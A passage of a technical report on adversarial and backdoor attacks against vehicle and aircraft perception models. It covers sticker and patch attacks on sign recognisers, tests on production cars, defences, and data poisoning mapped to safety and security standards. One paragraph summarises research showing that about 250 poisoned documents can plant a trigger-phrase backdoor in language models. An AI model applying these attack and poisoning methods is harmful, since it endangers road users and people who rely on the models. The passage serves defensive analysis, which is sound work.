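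The absence of known vulnerabilities is also weak evidence, because it depends on somebody having looked for them. Many researchers have examined a widely used image library, so a clean result there has some value, but perhaps nobody outside the supplier has examined a network used in one model of car.

### Measuring robustness

A tester can measure a neural network's resistance to attack directly. For all the usual measures, the tester must first specify what the attacker may change, for example "any change to the image up to a certain size".

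The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that produce a wrong output. **Empirical robustness** is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the tester tried. **Certified robustness** is the share of test images for which a mathematical proof shows that no permitted change can produce a wrong answer.

Suppose a sign recogniser gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right. An attack finds a change that causes an error for 350 of the 950, so the attack's success rate is 37% and the empirical robustness is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. A proof succeeds for 400 pictures, so the certified robustness is 40%. The true robustness lies between 40% and 60%. A better attack could lower the upper limit, and a better proof could raise the lower one.

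A high success rate shows that an attack works, but a low one may only mean that the attack was poor. If 300 random attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate for such attempts is below 1%. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses stickers deliberately and needs only one that works.

Certified robustness avoids this problem. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the majority answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning answer occurs with a probability of at least p (more than one half), no change to the original picture smaller than

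R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. To get the size of a change, one squares the change in each value, adds the squares and takes the square root.

The 32 × 32 picture has values from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. No change of that size can cause the 30 to be read as an 80. An attacker who spreads such a change evenly over all 3,072 values can alter each by about 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

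A sticker that covers a tenth of the picture and changes each value there by 0.5 affects 307 values. The size of the change is √307 × 0.5, or about 8.8, which is fifteen times the certified radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the sticker, which may or may not fool the model.

More computing increases the radius only a little. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, and R rises to 0.95. Stronger noise also increases the radius, but with too much noise the network can no longer classify the sign. Other methods certify a network against any patch up to a given area, which is a closer match to a sticker attack, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger patches.

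The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, so a car that relied on it would have to run the network many times for every picture. It covers only the pictures the tester certified, not new signs the car encounters on the road. It shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A network with a backdoor could read a sign with the trigger as 80 and still be certified with a large radius.

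None of these figures fits directly into the security process. A success rate of 37% is not a feasibility rating, because it does not measure how long the attacker needed or what knowledge the attack required. Testers could record both. If an expert with the model's weights and an ordinary printer needed nine days to make a working sticker, the car maker could enter nine days as the elapsed time in the attack-potential method. This would be an upper limit, since another expert might be faster.

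### Automotive guidance on testing

ISO/SAE 21434 has only general requirements on testing, and the working group prepared a separate report to explain them. BSI lists the report, ISO/SAE TR 8477:2026, *Cybersecurity verification and validation*, as published, with a date of 25 November 2026. The working group's public descriptions of the report do not discuss AI. Krzeszewski's December 2024 list of its topics includes example methods, the advantages and disadvantages of various tests, and off-the-shelf and reused components, but not machine learning.

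A tester could still apply some of that to a neural network. One planned topic is how to confirm that assumptions hold, and an analyst may well have recorded the assumption that road signs are genuine. The section on off-the-shelf parts could matter for pre-trained networks. Wooderson says the report focuses on objectives rather than solutions, so it is unlikely to prescribe an attack or a robustness measure.

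The report will refer to SAE International's *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (J3322, 2025) for particular methods. Both documents are informative, meaning that they set no requirements. A car maker that wants its supplier to measure how often the network misreads altered signs will therefore have to write that into the contract, along with the alterations to try and the result it will accept.

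## Inputs and scenes crafted to mislead a model

An attacker can mislead a car's model by putting a sticker on a road sign, without touching the car. This evasion attack leaves the model's weights, its software and the messages to and from it intact. Most of the protections that engineers add under DO-326A and ISO/SAE 21434 control who can read, change or send data, and an evasion attack requires none of these permissions.

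At start-up, the sign recogniser's camera unit checks the signature on its software and confirms that it is the approved version. The camera later records the altered sign accurately, but the network reads 80 instead of 30. The unit attaches a valid authentication code to the message, and the cruise control confirms that the message came from the camera and that nobody changed it on the way. The car speeds up even though every check has succeeded. Encrypting the message would not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to read it.

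*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists authentication of road markings and signs as an open gap. In aviation, the assessment excludes physical attacks, so it may not cover the equivalent case of lines painted beside a runway.

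### How an attacker finds a misleading input

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, x. Developers train a network f by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss L, which measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label y. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the same loss:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image and ε is the limit on the size of that change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as 80, minimises the loss for that answer instead. The limit can apply to the average change per pixel, the largest change to any pixel, or the number of pixels changed. A sticker attack has a different limit, because the attacker can change the pixels inside a small area as much as a printer allows but can't change any others.

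The gradient of the loss measures how the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. The simplest attack takes a single step, δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. In the simple 3,072-value model, this coordinated change was about 55 times as effective as random fuzzing. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps. Dede and colleagues show a photograph of a school bus that a well-known classifier labels correctly with a score of 1.00. After a change too faint for a person to notice, the classifier labels it guacamole with a score of 0.98, so a high score does not indicate that an image is genuine.

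Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have them can compute the change on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also misleads the target. This often works, because models trained for the same task tend to share some weaknesses, but it is unreliable. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the transfer rates that the inventors of three sign attacks had reported for academic models: 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%.

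### From an image file to a printed sign

A change to an image file that misleads a model may stop working once it is printed. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the camera then distorts what was printed. Light, viewing angle and motion blur also change as the car approaches.

Attackers deal with this by optimising over many simulated views at once. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give the core of the earlier attacks on stop signs as

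minimise over p: E[L(M(p, O, s, B), γ)], with s drawn from S

M places the patch p on the object O, scales the object to s pixels and puts it on a background B. S is the range of sizes at which the camera may see the object, and γ stands for the other inputs to the loss, such as the detector's threshold. The loss is low when the detector misses the object, and E averages the loss over the sizes in S. A patch can therefore have a low average loss but fail to hide the object at some distances, and a car may need to detect a stop sign at only one of those distances to stop in time.

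### The early demonstrations

Dede and colleagues' report describes what researchers had shown by 2021. In one case, researchers used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. Tesla cars read the sign as 85 and accelerated well past the limit. Another team used a projector on a drone to show false signs to Mobileye, a driver-assistance product. Researchers at Tencent set off a Tesla's automatic wipers with a screen placed in front of the car. They also found that stickers on the road might create a false lane, but had not shown this in real driving.

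*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier and describes the conditions as real-world driving. Dede and colleagues, apparently describing the same experiment, say the car drove around a track with genuine and altered signs beside it. These results show that an attacker can mislead some production systems, but not how many systems are vulnerable.

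Dede and colleagues also attacked a sign detector they had trained on German road scenes. One attack made the detector report more than 100 signs in a picture that contained two. It changed pixels throughout the image, so a real attacker would first need access to the car's computer, and access control would help. The other attack, which needs no such access, made a sticker-sized change that caused the detector to classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Both experiments altered recorded images, so they don't show what a car would have done.

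They rated the impact of altered signs as medium to high but the risk of a cascade as low, because an altered sign affects only passing cars. The low cascade rating is reasonable compared with a hacked update server, which could reach a whole fleet, but it understates the problem if the pattern works on other signs, since people can share it online.

The report recommended testing models and data throughout their life, extending security policies to suppliers of pre-trained models, preparing for incidents, and putting automotive, machine-learning and security experts on the same teams. Regulation has been slow to become more specific, but researchers have begun to measure whether misleading a network leads to bad driving.

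### Stop signs in simulation

Carmakers can reply to the early demonstrations that an attack that fools a network does not necessarily fool the car. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with five altered stop signs, made with three published attack methods against four object detectors. They printed the signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4, and ran the video through the detectors. They then put the measured detection rates into a driving simulator that also tracked objects, planned the car's path and controlled its speed. The simulated car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

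On average, the attacks hid the sign from the detectors about 45% of the time, and the most effective did so 71.2% of the time, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres, that detector missed the unaltered sign too, so the attack's nearly perfect scores there don't show that the alteration hid the sign. The average for the four nearer ranges is 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the genuine one.

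The attacks failed mainly because they were least effective at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. One of the altered signs was still recognised by its detector in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracking software, which keeps a record of an object from one frame to the next, therefore registered the sign in time for the car to brake.

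The team then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which the car has to decide. The results came from versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors:

| Detector | Sign hidden, all distances | Sign hidden, critical distances | Runs that crossed the stop line after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
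| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% figure came only after a further adjustment to the pattern. All of these runs had ended safely with the original attacks, so when an attack fails on a complete system, it may only mean that the attack's designers had not yet considered that system.

Two other results weaken the carmakers' reply. When the simulated car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², one of the original patterns caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. A car that brakes more gently must recognise the sign from further away, where the patterns work better. The team also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians and was designed only to fool the network. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs with this pattern and 82% with the redesigned version.

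These are simulations, though they use detection rates from real video. The attackers also designed the patterns with access to the target detectors or close copies of them.

### Four production cars

The best test of the carmakers' reply is on cars that people can buy. In a 2025 study presented at a leading security conference, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they designed their patterns on two public substitute models. They tried three attack methods against stop signs and 25 mph signs, using only signs that each car could recognise, which gave 30 combinations. Each attack aimed to hide the sign and counted as a success if the car failed to display it when it should have.

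Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both involving stop signs and the same car, succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. One of the three methods had reportedly fooled a commercial car before, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

The researchers suggest that memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). When the researchers accounted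 for memory, the calculated success rates of some earlier attacks, originally reported as about 50% to 90%, fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the network.

However, this memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the one car that the attacks fooled has it. Poor transfer from the substitute models is at least as good an explanation for why the attacks failed. If that is the reason, the protection depends on attackers not having the real network, and Breier and Hou's work on second-hand control units suggests that a manufacturer should not assume they lack it without testing.

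Memory also helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a false sign, each with a 10% probability, the sign enters its memory in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of approaches. The tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs. The sticker that turns 30 into 80 combines both kinds of attack, because the car has to miss the real limit and accept a false one. Whether memory would help or hinder that attack depends on which reading the car keeps when two conflict.

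The test conditions also limit the results, because the cars drove at 5 mph through an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Three failed attacks out of three are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted all of each brand's sales after testing only one of its models.

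The carmakers' reply is therefore partly right. A success rate measured on a neural network alone is weak evidence of the danger on the road, and a printed pattern from a research paper will probably fail on a given car. But two of these attacks worked every time on a popular brand's car, a higher success rate than their inventors had reported for transfer between academic models. A manufacturer can't know whether such attacks work on its own car until someone tests it, preferably with access to the real neural network.

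### Lanes, lidar and driving models that use language

Lane keeping may be more exposed than sign recognition, because the car steers continuously and has less time to correct a mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarises work by Sato and colleagues in which patterns on the road surface made automated lane centring steer out of the lane before a driver could react. The paper argues for tests on real hardware in a closed loop, where the car's response changes the camera's next images.

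*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) covers patches on the road that disturb lane centring and patches on the back of the car ahead that disturb cruise control. Because only some patches cause dangerous driving, the researchers insert false readings directly at the network's output, using values from earlier attacks. This is a good way to test whether the rest of the car can handle false readings, but it can't show how often a patch would cause them.

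Lidar measures distance with laser light, so a printed pattern that leaves an object's shape unchanged should have little effect on it. Dede and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers blinded lidar sensors, made them detect nonexistent objects, or misled the models that interpret the measurements. They found less research on lidar than on cameras, partly because lidar research lacks standard datasets. Sending false laser signals also differs from altering a sign, because the sensor's measurements are wrong before the model receives them.

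The newest targets are driving systems built on vision-language models, which interpret camera images and describe or plan the drive in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) uses patches designed without access to the models' internals to compare several camera-only systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch made for one such system also works on others. An attacker who can transfer a patch doesn't need confidential knowledge of the car, which affects the attack's feasibility rating.

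End-to-end driving systems combine steps that used to be separate. In the stop-sign simulation, a conventional tracker sat between the network's mistaken output and the brakes. A single model that turns images into driving decisions may have no such component, which leaves engineers no intermediate output to check. *AD²* (2026), which covers end-to-end systems, also considers interference with the camera's circuits that puts coloured stripes in the image. On an aircraft, DO-356A would exclude this interference as electromagnetic disturbance.

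### Aircraft

Airliners in service do not depend on learned models for critical control, so nobody can yet repeat the production-car test on them. The evidence for aircraft comes from research systems, and much of it concerns accidental errors.

In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) tested a system similar to the hypothetical runway detector. They designed a camera-based landing system for small airports without an instrument approach and ran it on a simulated Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aeroplane. They specified what a correct landing must look like, checked the specifications against data from real flights, and used a search program to find cases where the system violated them. Like an attacker, the program looks for failures instead of sampling typical flights, and it evaluates the whole landing, not just the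 network. But it isn't limited to conditions that an attacker could create, so a case it finds may be a safety problem without being a practical attack.

Outsiders would find it hard to test attacks on many other landing systems. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which provides datasets for this purpose, recent systems typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and their developers rarely describe the intended operating conditions in detail. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks as one of three significant challenges for otherwise accurate runway detectors.

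The results for cars don't apply directly to aircraft. A stop-sign attack often fails because the detector recognizes the sign for a moment as the car gets closer. False lines painted beside a runway stay in view throughout the approach and grow in the image just as real edges would, so combining many frames might only make the detector more confident in them. Finding out would require a single test that combines an attacker's search for effective markings, images of real runways and the complete landing system.

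Learned collision avoidance that uses the reported positions of other aircraft is easier to assess, because an attacker would have to forge transmissions, a threat that an engineer following DO-326A would already consider. A drone that navigates by camera has the same problem as the runway detector, and a small drone may carry fewer instruments to check the camera against.

### Dirt, stickers and the border with ISO 21448

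The distinction between mud on a sign and a malicious sticker comes from the text of ISO 21448. Its introduction assigns insufficiencies of AI algorithms and effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure, to ISO 21448, and attacks that exploit the vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2022). The scope of ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse excludes use intended to cause harm.

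The border therefore depends on intent. If a music fan puts a band's sticker on a 30 km/h sign and cars read it as 80, the case belongs to ISO 21448. If someone who knows about the misreading puts the same sticker in the same place, it is an attack. An engineer couldn't tell from the camera image which had happened.

ISO/SAE 21434 formally covers deliberate attacks on a model's inputs. Under its definitions, a neural network's sensitivity to stickers is a weakness, and a weakness is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it as part of an attack path. In practice, a gap in coverage appears when two teams divide the work.

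Suppose the safety team for the sign recogniser finds that mud on one part of a 30 sign makes the network read 80. ISO 21448 treats risk as a combination of probability and severity, so the team estimates how often this happens and gets a rate of once per million signs passed. If 2,000 cars with this network pass a particular sign every day, the team can expect one misreading there every 500 days. It might accept that rate and leave deliberate alterations to the security team because ISO 21448 excludes them.

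The security team sees that the safety team has analysed misread signs and accepted the result, so it concentrates on forged messages and software updates. An attacker then puts a sticker where the mud had been, and the sign is misread up to 2,000 times a day. Each team has a plausible reason to think the other has dealt with the problem.

Published work contains both halves of this misunderstanding. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a learned emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians. It leaves out security because ISO 21448 excludes attacks, so its conclusion applies only when nobody is trying to fool the system. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) describes specific attacks as out of scope of ISO/SAE 21434 and instead analyses attacks on sensors as performance limitations under ISO 21448. That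 overstates the exclusion, because ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to identify the attacks that apply to their product, even though it doesn't say how to handle particular ones.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to maintain communication between cybersecurity and related disciplines. A note names information technology security, functional safety and privacy, and the examples of what to exchange refer to ISO 26262. The list isn't exhaustive, but a company that copies it could have no link to the people who apply ISO 21448. ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 21448 are both due for revision, so their committees could add a link between them.

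A company can already use the safety team's record of conditions that trigger misreadings as a list of possible attacks, provided the security team ignores the column showing how often each condition occurs naturally. Dede and colleagues point out that the same technical problems underlie intentional and unintentional failures, so work on one helps with the other.

### Defences that act on perception

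The most direct defence is **adversarial training**, in which developers add misleading inputs with the correct labels to the training data. It makes the network more resistant to attacks like those in the training set, but a sign recogniser trained on small square stickers may still misread a sign with a long strip of tape on it. According to Dede and colleagues, adversarial training protects against only a limited set of attacks, reduces accuracy and increases training time.

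**Input checks** are meant to reject images that differ too much from the training data. Dede and colleagues describe these checks as computationally intensive and effective only against some attacks. Roads also contain many unusual but harmless things, and a strict check would reject many images of them.

Other defences change how the network learns, but several have failed against attacks designed to defeat them. Defensive distillation trains a network to give smoother outputs. Its inventors reported that it cut one attack's success rate from about 95% to below 1%, but in 2017 Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that succeeded against distilled networks every time. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven mainly made the gradient harder for an attacker to use. They broke six of these completely and one partly. If a supplier reports that its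 retrained network resists stickers, the car maker should therefore ask whether the testers knew about the defence and designed new stickers to defeat it.

**Consistency over time** is the defence with the clearest measurements on complete driving systems. In the stop-sign simulation, the tracker kept violations at zero under the original attacks, but the redesigned attacks raised them to between 10% and 100%. The tracker's settings involve a compromise. A typical tracker accepts an object after it appears in a set number of consecutive frames and drops it once it has been missing for another set number. Wang and colleagues took settings of four and six frames, respectively, from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and four and forty from a research paper.

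At 20 frames a second, six missing frames last 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels about 5 metres. Forty frames last 2 seconds, or about 31 metres. Remembering a sign through 40 missing frames instead of six makes a real sign much harder to hide, but it also keeps a false sign for longer. Requiring more frames before accepting an object makes false signs harder to introduce but real ones easier to hide. An engineer has to decide which error is worse, and that differs between a stop sign and a raised speed limit.

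Using several sensors helps when they measure different things. A pattern on a T-shirt may hide a pedestrian from a camera, but the person's body still reflects radar and laser light. Lidar helps less with speed signs because it can detect a sign's shape but can't normally read the number. Dede and colleagues suggest comparing the sign with a digital map or receiving the limit by radio from the roadside. Signing the radio message would let the car authenticate it, but would require equipping the roads and protecting the signing keys.

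An attacker may also mislead more than one sensor. Under the 2021 framework for sensor attacks, engineers determine which parts of the system fail when particular sensors are compromised, and whether the whole remains safe. They can do this without listing every misleading scene. If the car would still brake for a pedestrian when its camera fails to detect one, the manufacturer needs less evidence about the camera's network. The sign recogniser has no such backup as long as the cruise control accepts a new speed limit from the camera alone.

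## Attacks on training data and on the model itself

A sticker on a road sign can fool a sign-recognition network without changing the network itself. An attacker can also copy the network, or change it at any stage from the collection of training data to its use on the road. DO-326A and ISO/SAE 21434 give engineers good protections for the finished model file but very little for the data used to train it.

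| Stage | What an attacker can do | ISO/SAE 21434 | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Stage scenes, upload misleading pictures, change recordings in transit | No clause on data sources; clause 15 (risk assessment) if the analyst adds them | Assumptions about the security environment |
| Storing and labelling | Change pictures or labels | Clause 5 (company management), clause 7 (suppliers) | Part-IS |
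| Adopting a pre-trained network | Supply one with a backdoor | Clause 6 (off-the-shelf components), clause 7 | Supplier contract, Part-IS |
| Training | Tamper with scripts, libraries or the resulting file | Clause 5 (tools) | Part-IS |
| Delivery and updates | Replace the model file | Clauses 9 to 13 | DO-326A and DO-356A, DO-355A for airlines |
| Use in the vehicle | Read out, copy or alter the weights | Clauses 9 to 11 | DO-326A and DO-356A, for alteration |

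### How a backdoor works

During training, the developer adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss over all training examples. If an attacker has poisoned a share ρ of them, that average is

(1 − ρ) × L_clean(θ) + ρ × L_poison(θ)

L_clean is the average loss on the genuine examples, and L_poison is the average loss on the attacker's examples. Suppose the attacker adds a small yellow square to some pictures of 30 km/h signs and labels them 80. Genuine pictures don't contain the square, so the network can make both terms small by reading signs normally unless the square is present. Ordinary training tends to find such a solution, so the attacker doesn't need access to the training software.

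This is also why accuracy tests miss the backdoor. If a share q of the test pictures contains the trigger, and the trigger works with probability s, accuracy falls by about q × s. Ordinary road pictures don't contain the square, so q is zero. Even if one test picture in 10,000 contained it by chance, a backdoor that always worked would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) rates backdoors as more severe than other poisoning because they are easy to overlook when ordinary accuracy is high and the trigger is unknown.

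The backdoored network can even score higher on the test than a clean one if the attacker altered the collection before the developer divided it into training and test pictures. The test set then contains the same false labels, and reproducing them counts as correct.

Poisoning that makes a network worse at everything is easier to notice than targeted poisoning. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, reports that it also usually requires access to more of the data, whereas a targeted attack can succeed with a few well-chosen examples.

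Having a second person check every label would catch the 30 signs labelled 80, but not a **clean-label attack**, in which every label is correct. In *Mirage* (2026), the attacker adds a cluster of points to cars in recorded lidar data and keeps the label "car", so the network learns to associate the cluster with cars. The attacker later adds the cluster to a pedestrian or cyclist. The attack counts as a misclassification if the network no longer reports the person and instead reports a car within 3 metres.

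### Experiments on driving and flying tasks

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, poisoned the training images of four lane detectors. They used an image generator to add a small patch of mud or a traffic cone to the road where a network of the same type was most sensitive. The false labels removed the lanes, moved them 60 pixels sideways or rotated them by 9 degrees.

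*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on a world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of a driving video. A second network uses the prediction to plan the car's path. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the world model's four input frames and left the four frames it had to predict unaltered, so it learned to predict that the rider would vanish. The planning network received only clean data.

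Two other experiments used simpler triggers. The trigger in *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on object detectors, is a person holding an umbrella overhead. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) covers a network that learns to imitate an expert's control actions in a simulated task. The attacker adds a 3 × 3-pixel red patch to the corner of some images paired with the expert action "gas" and leaves all labels unchanged.

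Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to the runway detector in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*. They extracted over 5,000 pictures of landing pads from video filmed by a small aircraft, and added a 5 × 5 chessboard pattern and false labels to part of the training set.

| Experiment | Share poisoned | Result with the trigger | Performance without it |
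|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, one detector on city roads | 10% | 76.4% average success | Accuracy 74.2%, against 75.0% for a clean network |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% | Rider vanishes and car drives on in 86.2% of cases, against 12.5% for a clean model | No loss |
| *CIS-BA* | 0.9% or more | Success rate levels off | Stable |
| *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* | 2.31% | "Gas" almost every time | Close to a clean network |
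| Ahmari and colleagues | 30% | Accuracy 73.3% | Accuracy 96.4% |

The aviation result is the weakest. With the trigger present, the network still classified 73.3% of pictures correctly, even though the attackers had altered nearly a third of the training set. The paper also reports no separate network trained on unaltered data, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the pattern merely covering part of the landing pad.

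The rider experiment is more worrying because the poisoned world model did slightly better than the clean one on the ordinary tests, with a path error of 33.8 against 37.2 (lower is better). A developer choosing between the two on those scores would pick the one with the backdoor. However, Shuai and colleagues tested one driving system on recorded video, where the planned path does not affect later frames, so they did not measure collisions.

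Similar objects also partly activated the backdoor. The full failure occurred in 31.4% of cases with a yellow bicycle and 24.6% with a rider in blue. A tester who tried many kinds of riders might therefore notice a problem without guessing the exact trigger, though whether similar objects activate the backdoor depends on how carefully the attacker chose the examples.

For the lane detectors, the success rate is usually the share of points along the lanes that ended up where the attacker wanted them. In a physical test, Liao and colleagues photographed real cones on four closed roads by day and night. They ran the pictures through the network and measured a success rate of 57%, but did not let the network steer a car.

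A backdoor triggered by mud complicates the division of work between ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended function, and ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity. A safety engineer who saw the lane detector fail near a patch of mud would probably record it as an ordinary weakness of the function. The team would then retrain the detector on more images of mud without asking who supplied the original training images.

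Liao and colleagues trained a poisoned detector on clean data for another 50 rounds, but this reduced the success rate of the sideways-shift attack only from 74.2% to 63.7%. Removing 400 of the 512 neurons in one layer reduced the attack's success rate to 15.9%, but also cut ordinary accuracy from 74.2% to 21.2%. A vision-language model asked to check the pictures for anomalies beforehand flagged only 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

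*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found no known poisoning incidents outside research as of March 2024. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would look like an ordinary perception error, and investigators would need the training data to tell the two apart.

### How many examples an attacker needs

A larger dataset is not necessarily safer from poisoning, although engineers tend to think of poisoning as a percentage, which suggests that it is. The strongest evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make the finished model produce gibberish after that phrase.

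The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 such documents, although the largest model had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors.

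It is unclear whether this applies to driving, because the experiments involved text and simple behaviours, and none of the vehicle experiments in the table varied the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. If an attack's success depends on the share of examples poisoned, a developer with a million pictures is safe from an attacker who can alter only a few hundred, but if it depends on the number, the size of the dataset offers little protection.

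A few hundred altered images can be enough when the dataset is small. The lane experiments also used a set of about 3,600 motorway training images. With 10% of them altered, about 360, the attack on the same detector had an average success rate of 90.8%. One labelling contractor could alter 360 images in a few days.

### Supplier agreements and the development environment

Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434, which covers work shared between customers and suppliers, is the main way the standard applies to companies that handle training data. The customer has to assess the supplier's ability to do the security work, include security in its request for a quotation, and agree with the supplier on who does what. The car maker could use this agreement to demand a list of data sources, records of who changed which labels, and permission to test the network with triggers of its own. The clause doesn't mention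 any of these, so the car maker has to know to ask for them.

UN Regulation 155 legally requires a manufacturer to show how it manages its dependencies on contracted suppliers. However, a labelling company hired by the camera supplier faces the demands only if the supplier passes them on. The manufacturer could also assume that the supplier's assurances are true. Breier and Hou explain that a manufacturer which retains a risk on this basis must record its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", and may then monitor whether the claim still holds. One such claim would be that the supplier protects its labels.

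Within each company, clause 5 of ISO/SAE 21434 covers the training software if that software counts as a tool. The clause also recommends an information security management system for documents and other engineering outputs. A developer could reasonably store training data under the same controls, but the clause only recommends them, and training images aren't obviously among the outputs it covers.

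DO-356A is narrower still, because its assurance levels apply to security measures, which training images are not. An applicant could declare the training server's access controls a security measure, but that server is normally outside the aircraft's security perimeter.

The European Part-IS rules apply much more directly to the server. According to EASA, the part for design and production organisations took effect on 16 October 2025, four months before the rest. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), the guidance for these organisations, covers every role, process and information system that may cause or contribute to consequences for aviation safety. A server that trains a runway detector is in scope because an intruder there could cause a wrong approach years later.

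Under the guidance, a company has to identify everything an attacker could reach and every connection with another organisation that could expose it. It then has to treat unacceptable risks throughout the life of each asset, including risks from its supply chain and contracted services. A company that believes it poses no security risk to aviation safety can apply for an exemption, but it has to support the application with a documented risk assessment. A supplier of trained networks would find it hard to justify an exemption.

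Part-IS still leaves gaps. It binds organisations that hold an aviation approval, so a labelling company or a university that publishes a dataset will usually be covered only as a supplier to one of them. It also produces evidence about how a company manages information security, not whether a particular neural network is secure. An inspector could find the management system in good order while one of the company's neural networks contains a backdoor from a downloaded dataset.

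Car makers have no equally direct rule, but they can choose to include the training environment in their analysis. Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues did this in *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, written for a French research project on automated road transport. Their reference architecture includes the vehicle, the roadside units, the traffic control centre and the developer's premises, where staff gather training data and prepare model updates. An analyst who starts from that architecture will at least consider an attack on the training data.

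### Data from the public and from customers' vehicles

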